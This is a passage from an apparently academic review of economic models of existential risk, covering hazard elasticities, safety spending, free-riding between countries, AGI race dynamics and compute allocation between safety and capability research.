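| By 35% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
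| Twofold | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Fivefold | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Tenfold | 0.77 | 1.07 |

Aschenbrenner's illustrative ε of 0.4 fits only the first row, where risk rises by 35%, which is not a manyfold increase. In the last row, ε exceeds the limit above which catastrophe is certain in his model, even with the highest research scale effect he considers. If the safety share rose, ε would have to be larger still. So someone who accepts the argument and believes that risk has grown tenfold should conclude that catastrophe is certain. Aschenbrenner takes this possibility seriously but sets it aside, partly because no intervention would then affect long-run survival.

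The argument uses safety's share of spending in place of the ratio of safety output to consumption output, which is right only if technology advances equally in both sectors. Even with a constant share, consumption output could grow twentyfold while safety output grew only fivefold because few scientists worked on safety. With ε = 0.3 and β = 0.4, the hazard would then rise by 29%, although ε is smaller than β. Aschenbrenner's own simulation has this kind of lag, since workers move into safety before scientists do.

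The argument also assumes that δ̄ never changes. If the discovery of nuclear weapons raises δ̄ tenfold, the hazard rises sharply whatever ε and β are. With the same two exponents, and both outputs growing twentyfold, the hazard would end up 7.4 times as high. Some of Aschenbrenner's evidence looks more like a sudden jump than steady growth. He quotes a 2016 remark about the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close it thinks the world is to disaster. The remark was that no such clock was needed before 1945, though the world economy had already been growing for a long time by then.

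The parameter ε may capture the average effect of the dangerous discoveries that growing economies keep making, but a handful of discoveries in one century is too few to estimate that average.

### Numbers from other research

The research scale effect, R, matters because safety work can offset ε only up to 1 + R times β. Aschenbrenner takes his range for R, 1/2 to 2, from a 2010 paper by Charles Jones and Paul Romer. He adds that newer work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues points to the low end, since it found sharply diminishing returns to research in many sectors. Yet his simulation uses an R of 1.8, near the top of the range.

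This choice makes the future look much safer. If R were 1/2 and the other values stayed the same, Aschenbrenner's long-run formulas imply that the hazard would fall by about 0.03% a year instead of 0.24%, and would take about 2,500 years to halve instead of 280. A hazard that started at 0.1% and fell that slowly would leave a 3% chance of survival. The range also describes the economy as a whole, and Aschenbrenner applies it to safety research because he sees no reason to think such research works differently.

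The evidence that γ is above 1 is better. Economists have estimated γ from the prices of risky assets, how much people choose to work, and how readily they shift spending between years. In the standard utility function, γ is the inverse of the last measure, so a value of 0.5 means a γ of 2. Most estimates of that measure are well below 1. For the rate of impatience, Aschenbrenner cites financial data that suggest 2% to 5% a year, and the 1.5% that William Nordhaus uses in his climate model.

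These estimates come from people's choices about their own money and time at roughly today's incomes, but the models apply them to much richer people who face extinction. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that individuals may accept more risk of their own death than humanity would accept of extinction, because a person who dies can leave children behind. If so, what people pay for their own safety understates what they would pay to prevent extinction. γ also describes only what people want, so we could not use even a good estimate of it to work out how the hazard responds to consumption or safety.

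The hazard rate of 0.1% a year is only a convention among economists. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites Toby Ord's estimate of one in six and the 2008 Oxford survey's 19%, along with the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% chance that civilisation collapses by 2100, although a collapse need not be permanent. These imply average hazard rates of about 0.18%, 0.23% and 0.7% a year. Such guesses don't show that 0.1% is wrong, but the choice of rate has large effects. Scaling up the whole hazard curve in Aschenbrenner's simulation to match Ord's figure would cut the chance of survival from 19.3% to about 5%, if nothing else changed.

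### How much does the world spend on safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare Ord's estimate of $100 million a year with Thomas Moynihan's argument that people 300 years ago had essentially no concept of humanity destroying itself. They infer that nobody was trying to prevent it then, so the share of resources that society gives up for safety has risen from zero.

This supports the direction of the trend, but the level is extremely uncertain. In the 2019 simulation, 5% of workers are in safety, which is about 40,000 times Ord's figure as a share of the world economy.

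Under the planner's condition, a safety share of 5% implies that people value the whole future as much as 160 years of consumption, while a share as small as Ord's implies that they value it as much as only a day or two. The second valuation is absurd, so either safety output includes much more than Ord counted, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe, or society spends far less on safety than the planner would.

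### A society with no safety output

The 2019 formula has a serious problem if almost nobody worked on safety in the past. H^(−β) grows without limit as H approaches zero, so the formula gives a society with no safety output an infinite hazard rate. But Aschenbrenner believes that risk was low when safety effort was close to zero.

The problem appears well before H reaches zero. Suppose the world economy was once a hundredth of its present size, and consumption and safety technology were equally advanced. If today's hazard rate is 0.1% and today's safety share is 5%, the formula with ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3 gives these hazard rates for the smaller economy.

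| Safety share at the time | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06% |
| 0.5% | 0.13% |
| 0.05% | 0.25% |
| One millionth | 1.6% |
| None | Infinite |

Even the first row is hard to believe, because it gives a society without nuclear weapons or modern biology a 6% chance of destroying itself each century. In the other rows, the past was more dangerous than the present. A larger ε would lower most of these figures, but no value of ε would make the last one finite.

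Growiec and Prettner have the same problem when they apply Aschenbrenner's formula to an AI that has taken over the economy and does nothing about safety. They set H to zero, which should make extinction immediate, but then write the hazard as proportional to C^ε, as if H were 1.

A simple repair is to add a constant amount of protection, H₀, that society has without trying:

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · (H + H₀)^(−β)

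For example, remote settlements give some protection against a pandemic even if nobody founded them for that purpose. The hazard is then finite when H is zero.

But this repair also undermines the argument that ε is larger than β, because the past century would look similar whichever exponent was larger. Suppose ε is 0.3, β is 0.4, and H₀ equals today's safety output. A society a hundredth of today's size with no safety output would have had a third of today's hazard. The hazard would then have tripled while the safety share rose from zero, which is the pattern Aschenbrenner describes, even though ε is smaller than β. If both outputs keep growing at the same rate, the hazard peaks at about 5% above today's level once the economy has tripled in size, and then falls.

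Trammell and Aschenbrenner avoid the infinite hazard in their later model because x, the fraction of possible consumption that policy allows, cannot exceed 1. A society with no safety effort has an x of 1 and a hazard of δ̄ · T^a. With a = 1, as in their simulation, such a society with a hundredth of today's technology has a hundredth of today's hazard, which fits the history much better than an infinite hazard does.

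The cap also means that the first safety efforts are no longer extremely effective. Changing the function near x = 1, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest, could restore that effectiveness while keeping the hazard finite. For example, if the hazard were proportional to 1 − √(1 − x), giving up 0.01% of consumption would lower it by 1%, and giving up 1% would lower it by 10%.

There is still no evidence for the value of b, the most important parameter in the later model. As long as society gives up very little for safety, x is close to 1, and so is x^b for any moderate value of b. If technology grew twentyfold while the hazard grew tenfold, a would be about 0.77, but b could be 0.5 or 5. Survival is possible only if b is larger than a, and we can't determine whether it is from a record of rising risk and little safety effort.

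### Does consumption cause the danger?

According to *Summary*, Thorstad objects that technology, not consumption, drives the most worrying risks. If so, the 2019 model gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

The objection matters because much of the fall in risk in that model comes from holding back consumption. In the simulation, consumption per person grows in the long run by 0.5% a year, although it could grow by 1.8%. Suppose the hazard depended instead on potential consumption output, meaning what the economy could produce if everyone worked in consumption. If consumption technology kept advancing at its normal rate, this potential output would grow by 2.8% a year, including 1% from population growth. Safety output can't permanently grow any faster, even if nearly everyone works on safety. With ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, the hazard would then rise by 0.28% a year forever, so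 the existential risk Kuznets curve would never turn downward.

Society could still lower the hazard by moving scientists out of consumption research, which would slow the development of dangerous technology. But it would have to restrain invention, not just the use of inventions.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with Thorstad that people have mostly asserted, without a strong defence, that we live in a "time of perils" in which today's danger is temporary. But they believe his criticism doesn't apply to their newer model, because there technology raises the hazard directly. The planner can still bring the hazard down, because a lower x reduces the danger from all existing technology by the same percentage.

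This answers the objection that the model has the wrong source of danger, but it relies on the assumption that society can make any technology almost harmless by giving up enough consumption. That assumption is reasonable for an industrial process that a government can ban, but much less so for a method of making pathogens that a small group could use once someone has published it.

Even a small exception would change the result. Suppose policy can reduce 99% of the danger from technology but can't affect the other 1%:

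δ = δ̄ · T^a · (0.99 · x^b + 0.01)

If the hazard is 0.1% today and x is 1, the part that policy can't affect is 0.001% a year. With a = 1 and technology growing 2% a year, that part alone reaches 0.1% in about 230 years and keeps rising. The total hazard might fall for a while, but catastrophe would eventually be certain whatever the planner did. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore haven't resolved Thorstad's main doubt about whether more spending on safety can contain the worst risks.

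### Several risks, and potencies that change

Both models use the same exponents for every kind of danger, but nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI may respond differently to growth and to safety work. If each risk has its own ε and β, the total hazard no longer follows a single power formula.

Suppose 90% of today's 0.1% hazard comes from risks with ε = 0.3 and β = 0.4, and 10% comes from a risk with ε = 0.5 and β = 0.3. If both outputs grow 2% a year, the larger part falls by 0.2% a year while the smaller part rises by 0.4%. The total falls to 0.082% over about 250 years, then rises, and is back above 0.1% about 470 years from now. Anyone who estimated a single pair of exponents during the first two centuries would conclude that growth makes the world safer, even though X is infinite.

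Society could change this outcome by directing safety work at the growing risk. A single H can't represent that choice, so estimating the exponents separately for each risk would be better for practical decisions.

The exponents may also change over time. For example, early safety research might achieve little and later research much more. Suppose ε is always 0.4, while β is 0.1 for the next century and 0.5 afterwards, with both outputs again growing 2% a year. The initial values are far beyond the limit at which catastrophe becomes certain in the 2019 model, even with an R of 2. But the hazard would rise for only a century and then fall by 0.2% a year, which gives a 35% chance of survival.

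### Hazards that rise more slowly

Growiec and Prettner keep a single source of danger, but their two milder formulas make it grow more slowly. In the notation used here, the first is

δ = ε · ln C

and the second is

δ = δ_max · (1 − e^(−k(C−1)))

where δ_max is a ceiling and k determines how quickly the hazard approaches it. Both apply only when C is at least 1, and both start from a hazard of zero.

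In the first formula, ε sets the overall level of the hazard and is no longer an elasticity. The elasticity is 1/ln C, which shrinks as consumption grows, from 0.43 when C is 10 to 0.22 when C is 100.

The next table compares the formulas with safety held constant. The assumed values are C = 10 and a hazard of 0.1% today, ε = 0.4 in the power formula, and a ceiling of 0.2%.

| Consumption compared with today | Power formula | Logarithm | Ceiling |
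|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10 times | 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| 100 times | 0.63% | 0.30% | 0.20% |
| 10,000 times | 4.0% | 0.50% | 0.20% |

At 2% growth, consumption takes about 460 years to reach the last row. Growiec and Prettner think an economy run entirely by machines could eventually grow as fast as computing power, which they estimate grows 20% to 30% a year. At 25% growth, consumption would reach the last row in about 40 years.

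Neither formula includes safety output, H. If it is restored by multiplying the logarithmic formula by H^(−β), the scale effect no longer determines whether society survives. When C and H both grow at steady rates, ln C rises linearly while H^(−β) falls exponentially, so the hazard eventually falls for any β above zero.

Suppose β is 0.3, both outputs grow 2% a year, and the safety share never changes. With the power formula and an ε of 0.4, the hazard rises forever and catastrophe is certain. With the logarithmic formula, the hazard rises by about 6% over the next fifty years and then falls. X is 0.41, so the chance of survival is 66%.

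Yet the two formulas give almost the same elasticity today. If consumption output rises by 1%, the hazard rises by 0.40% with the power formula and by 0.43% with the logarithmic one. We therefore could not tell which future to expect even if we had a very good estimate of today's elasticity.

The models also have to hold for a very long time. Thorstad points out that humanity would need a risk of less than two in a million per century to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years. If the hazard started at 0.1% a year and fell at the long-run rate in Aschenbrenner's simulation, it would take about 4,500 years to reach that level.

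The case for spending more on safety depends much less on the shape of the hazard function. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction from AI across a wide range of parameter values, even if utility can grow without limit as people get richer.

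## What if safety is underprovided, as in a race to build AI?

The planner in the growth models considers how a lower hazard benefits everyone. In reality, governments and companies make the decisions, and each pays for its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so they tend to provide too little safety. In the growth models, this raises the hazard at every level of technology, but it doesn't by itself make faster progress harmful. Faster progress becomes harmful if it leaves too little time for safety work, as it can in recent models of AI development.

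### Why each country does too little

Protection against a worldwide catastrophe is a global public good. If one country pays for a system that detects new pathogens early, people everywhere are safer. The country can't exclude foreigners who didn't pay, and protecting them doesn't leave its own citizens less protected. Each country can therefore hope that others will pay.

Aschenbrenner's condition for the best division of workers gives a rough idea of the shortfall. Suppose the world consists of ten identical countries, and each cares only about its own people. If one of them raises its safety output by 1%, world safety output rises by only 0.1%, so the country gets a tenth of the benefit that the planner would count. It also ignores nine tenths of the danger from its own consumption. Each country then chooses

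L_H/L_C = β · (δṽ/10)/(1 − ε · (δṽ/10))

In Aschenbrenner's simulation, the planner puts 5% of workers into safety today and the hazard is 0.1% a year. With ten countries and the same ṽ, the safety share is about 0.9% and the hazard is 0.17% a year. The share stays above 0.5%, a tenth of the planner's, because a higher hazard gives each country more reason to protect itself.

Free-riding does more damage in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model. Suppose each of ten countries causes a tenth of the hazard and chooses how much of its possible consumption to allow. Once all ten restrict consumption, the hazard at a given level of technology is about 10^(b/(b+γ−1)), or 6.3, times as high as under the planner. They also start restricting consumption about 77 years later than the planner would, when the hazard has reached nearly 0.8% a year. The chance of survival from today drops from 65% to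 roughly 10%. The hazard still falls eventually, because γ is above 1.

### Spending too little even by ordinary standards

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume optimal policy, and they acknowledge that under worse policy, acceleration could improve safety less or even reduce it. But they argue that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the safety efforts that growth would have brought forward. They also cite an argument that actual policy is far from optimal.

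That argument comes from Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They use the cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to other policies, and focus on the United States. They take Toby Ord's estimates that the next hundred years carry a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% risk of a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They assume that each catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people. An American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

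US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, a programme that cut this 1% risk by a thousandth of its size would be worth $100 to each American, or about $34 billion to the whole country. Since this counts only Americans alive today, the United States would gain from such a programme even if no other country contributed, so free-riding between countries can't be the whole explanation for low spending.

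The risk estimates are personal judgements, and Shulman and Thornley accept that the danger may be lower this decade than in later ones. They also count some catastrophes from which humanity could recover, so their 1% is not an estimate of cumulative risk X.

They argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave great weight to future generations. Aschenbrenner's simulation gives less reason for confidence, because civilisation has only a 19.3% chance of survival even though the planner spends exactly what impatient people want.

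### What underprovision means for acceleration and safety work

If countries free-ride to the same degree at every level of technology, neutral acceleration still reduces the time spent at each level. In the later model with ten countries, doubling the growth rate would halve X and raise the chance of survival from roughly 10% to roughly 30%. Under the planner, the same change raises it from 65% to about 81%. Underprovision can make neutral acceleration more valuable because there is more risk to reduce.

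This assumes that countries tighten their policies as technology advances, however fast it advances. If safety depends on institutions that improve on a fixed schedule, faster technology can instead make catastrophe certain. If governments never respond and technology keeps raising the hazard, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

Rivalry may also weaken the link between wealth and caution. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". In the draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) finds that if racing raises consumption, the racers eventually become rich enough to stop. But the outcome in that model is still often worse than it could be, and a catastrophe may come before then.

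Underprovision strengthens the case for targeted safety work more clearly. Under Aschenbrenner's planner, moving one worker in a hundred into safety lowers consumption by slightly more than people think the lower hazard is worth. In the 2019 version with ten countries, the same move in every country would lower the hazard by 21% and consumption by about 1%. People would value the lower hazard at about 6% of consumption, so even someone with no special concern for the distant future should want the move.

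A country that made the move alone would lower the hazard by only about 3% and would gain slightly less than it gave up. The other countries might also cut their own safety work in response. An agreement in which they all contribute is therefore worth much more than the same effort by one country.

### How much danger from AI would people accept?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) examines when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In its simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people use it, but each year also brings a 1% or 2% chance of human extinction. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up". Society chooses how many years to continue, and all the resulting growth and risk then arrive at once.

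The choice depends on ũ, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption is around $40,000. At a 1% risk, another year of AI costs people the equivalent of 6% of consumption and brings them 10%, so they continue. When γ is 1 or more, ũ rises as they get richer, and they stop when

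ũ = g/δ

where g is the growth from a year of AI and δ is the risk. With these numbers, they stop when ũ reaches 10.

| γ | Years of AI growth | Final consumption, compared with today | Accepted chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.25 times | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

The row for γ = 1.5, the value in Aschenbrenner's simulation, comes from applying Jones's formula, and the other rows are Jones's own results. If the risk is 2% a year, another year of it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, so society should stop immediately at every value of γ in the table.

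When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption would not justify a large risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly finds that a planner with γ above 1 tolerates very little extinction risk, no matter how fast AI makes the economy grow.

Medical progress is an important exception. In slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) reports that people with a γ of 3 would accept a risk of about 25% if AI halved mortality rates. Additional years of life don't lose value the way additional consumption does, and someone who cares only about their own survival doesn't care whether they die from AI or cancer. The result would change for someone who also cared about people not yet born, since cancer can't cause human extinction.

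Stopping is perfectly safe in this model because existing technology poses no danger. The model also has no safety research and only one decision-maker. Jones wonders in the slides whether entrepreneurs might not be very risk averse. If the head of an AI lab had a γ of 1 and the public had a γ of 2, the head would accept a 33% chance of extinction, while the public would accept 4%.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

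Jones's second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of GDP a year.

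But this is only what people would pay to remove the risk completely, and safety spending may not achieve that. In the model, a one-time investment reduces a one-time risk. If s is the share of income spent, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η · δ · V

Here δ is the probability of catastrophe, V is the value of the future measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. This condition is almost the same as Aschenbrenner's, but it uses η in place of β and leaves out the danger from consumption.

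Jones deliberately uses low values. With a risk of 1%, a V of 180 and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 1.8% of its income. With an η of 0.3, the value Aschenbrenner uses for β, it should spend 35%. Nobody has measured η, so the model supports a large increase in spending more strongly than it supports any particular amount.

In the slides, Jones says it is easy to justify spending $100 billion a year in the United States, about a third of 1% of GDP. That is a thousand times Ord's estimate of explicit world spending on existential risk in 2020. Jones notes that AI labs don't account for the full risk they impose on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run AI, and use the money to subsidise safety. This would tend to slow AI development and speed up safety work, which is the aim of differential technological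 development.

### How competition shifts effort from safety to speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

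A much cruder example shows how competition affects this choice. Suppose n firms have equal resources, and each puts a fraction z into speed. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and the winner's AGI is safe with probability 1 − z. A firm gets a prize if it wins safely and nothing otherwise, so it treats extinction as no worse than losing. If all the firms reason in this way, each chooses

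z = (n − 1)/(2n − 1)

The chance of catastrophe is 33% with two firms, 44% with five and 47% with ten. A firm that chose more safety would lower everyone's risk but would be more likely to lose the race.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed and the winner's AGI is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes it more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances.

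Governments may face a similar problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would leave less time and fewer resources for safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of coming second leads competitors to undervalue waiting. It cites AI labs that have shut down safety teams, although these closures don't show how much the labs' total safety work changed.

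In the usual argument for racing, each country does better by racing whether or not the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If that is right, restraint can be in a country's own interest.

### When safety and capability need the same computing power

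In three papers on AI development, the economist Li Gan models labs that divide their computing power, or compute, between customers, capability research and safety research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes the hazard per month as

hazard = [state(F) + step(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

F is the most advanced AI's capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Ḟ is how fast it rises. The first term is state risk, and the second is transition risk, which Gan calls step hazard. Each unit of progress adds the same step hazard however quickly it happens, which corresponds to a ζ of 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both kinds of risk by the same percentage.

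Safety research is much more effective under this formula than under the 2019 formula with C and H. In the 2019 formula, with β = 0.3, each halving of the hazard takes about ten times as much safety output. In Gan's scenario, each halving takes the same amount of new knowledge as the last, which takes about eight months to produce if 5% of compute goes to safety research and 2.9 months if all of it does. With all compute in safety research, cutting a hazard by a factor of 57 would take about 17 months. In the 2019 formula, the same cut would take about 700,000 times as much safety output.

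Gan also assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute devoted to it, not on the amount. If a lab doubles its total compute and keeps the shares the same, capability research speeds up by 41% and the danger arrives sooner, but safety research doesn't speed up.

The next table shows how much this matters. It uses Gan's parameters, but the calculation is not his. It compares three speeds, each with 5% of compute going to safety research. In the middle column, safety knowledge depends only on how far AI has advanced. In the last column, it builds up over time, as Gan assumes.

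| Time from first to last capability level | Chance of catastrophe if safety knowledge depends on capability | Chance of catastrophe if it builds up over time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 65% | 87% |
| 18 months (full speed) | 75% | 75% |
| 36 months | 88% | 43% |

In the middle column, slower progress is more dangerous because it prolongs the state risk, as in the neutral accelerations that Trammell and Aschenbrenner study. In the last column, the extra safety knowledge outweighs that danger. Reality may fall between these two cases, since better AI might make safety researchers more productive. Someone deciding whether to slow AI down therefore needs to know how much safety research depends on access to more advanced AI.

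In Gan's model, the hazard keeps falling during a pause if safety research continues, so stopping doesn't make catastrophe certain as it does in the growth models. With his parameters, stopping permanently at the first capability level would add only about 0.027 to X, while stopping at the halfway level would add about 0.62 because the AI in use by then is much more dangerous.

Slow but steady progress doesn't make catastrophe certain either, because the danger ends at the last capability level. This removes one of the main arguments for growth from the earlier models.

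These probabilities rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, including its guess that a strict safety regime would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would have the same effect. The large benefit of extra time for safety research is therefore partly built into the model.

### How much compute should go to safety, and when

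A lab can get more compute for safety by serving customers less or by slowing capability research. In his paper on compute allocation, Gan considers a plan in which customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during full-speed development. If all the freed compute goes to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 51%. Assuming a full-speed risk of 25% instead, the chance falls to 14%. In both cases, the cumulative hazard (the rate of risk added up over time) drops by about half.

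In Gan's model, the best plan is to put more resources into safety early, relative to customer services, because safety knowledge gained early protects against all later danger. In the growth models, by contrast, people put a larger share of their effort into safety as they become richer. Gan's lab doesn't wait until it is richer to prioritize safety, because Gan values customer services equally at every date and the danger ends after a fixed stage of development.

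If customers would get more than 63.5% of all compute once development ends, they lose a lot from delay, so taking compute from them now is less harmful than slowing capability research. Otherwise, slowing capability research is less harmful. The choice also depends on how much of its compute the lab uses for research. Gan cites one lab where, according to its accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. With a research share that high, slowing research is less harmful in either case.

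A regulator also has to set rules before knowing how productive safety research will be. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a promise to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling and delay development by at most a year. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from the most advanced AI in the scenario would be 57 times the ceiling. At the assumed productivity, the lab needs at least 17.2 months of safety research, and it has 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both limits, and the regulator has to accept a higher hazard or a longer delay.

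### Slowing down when a rival does not

A country that slows its own labs can raise the risk for everyone. In a scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a rival country starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the rival takes 12 months to catch up. Two unilateral rules, a cap on monthly risk and a requirement that labs do their research with older AI models, reduce the risk from the leader's AI but increase the global risk. Both mainly slow the leader late in development, when AI is very capable and the rival can catch up.

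A joint pause lowers the risk for both countries, but each could gain by secretly continuing. They need to detect cheating early enough to respond, which gets harder as their compute grows. By month 24 of a pause, the rival could reach the leader's level in 5.7 months instead of 12. Under Gan's assumptions about monitoring costs and national interests, the agreement can last until about month 19.

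If both countries also commit to safety research and verify that the other is doing it, the agreement can last until about month 25. Without that commitment, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about month 32, while doubling the cost makes it unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, nearly twice as long as the longest of these agreements.
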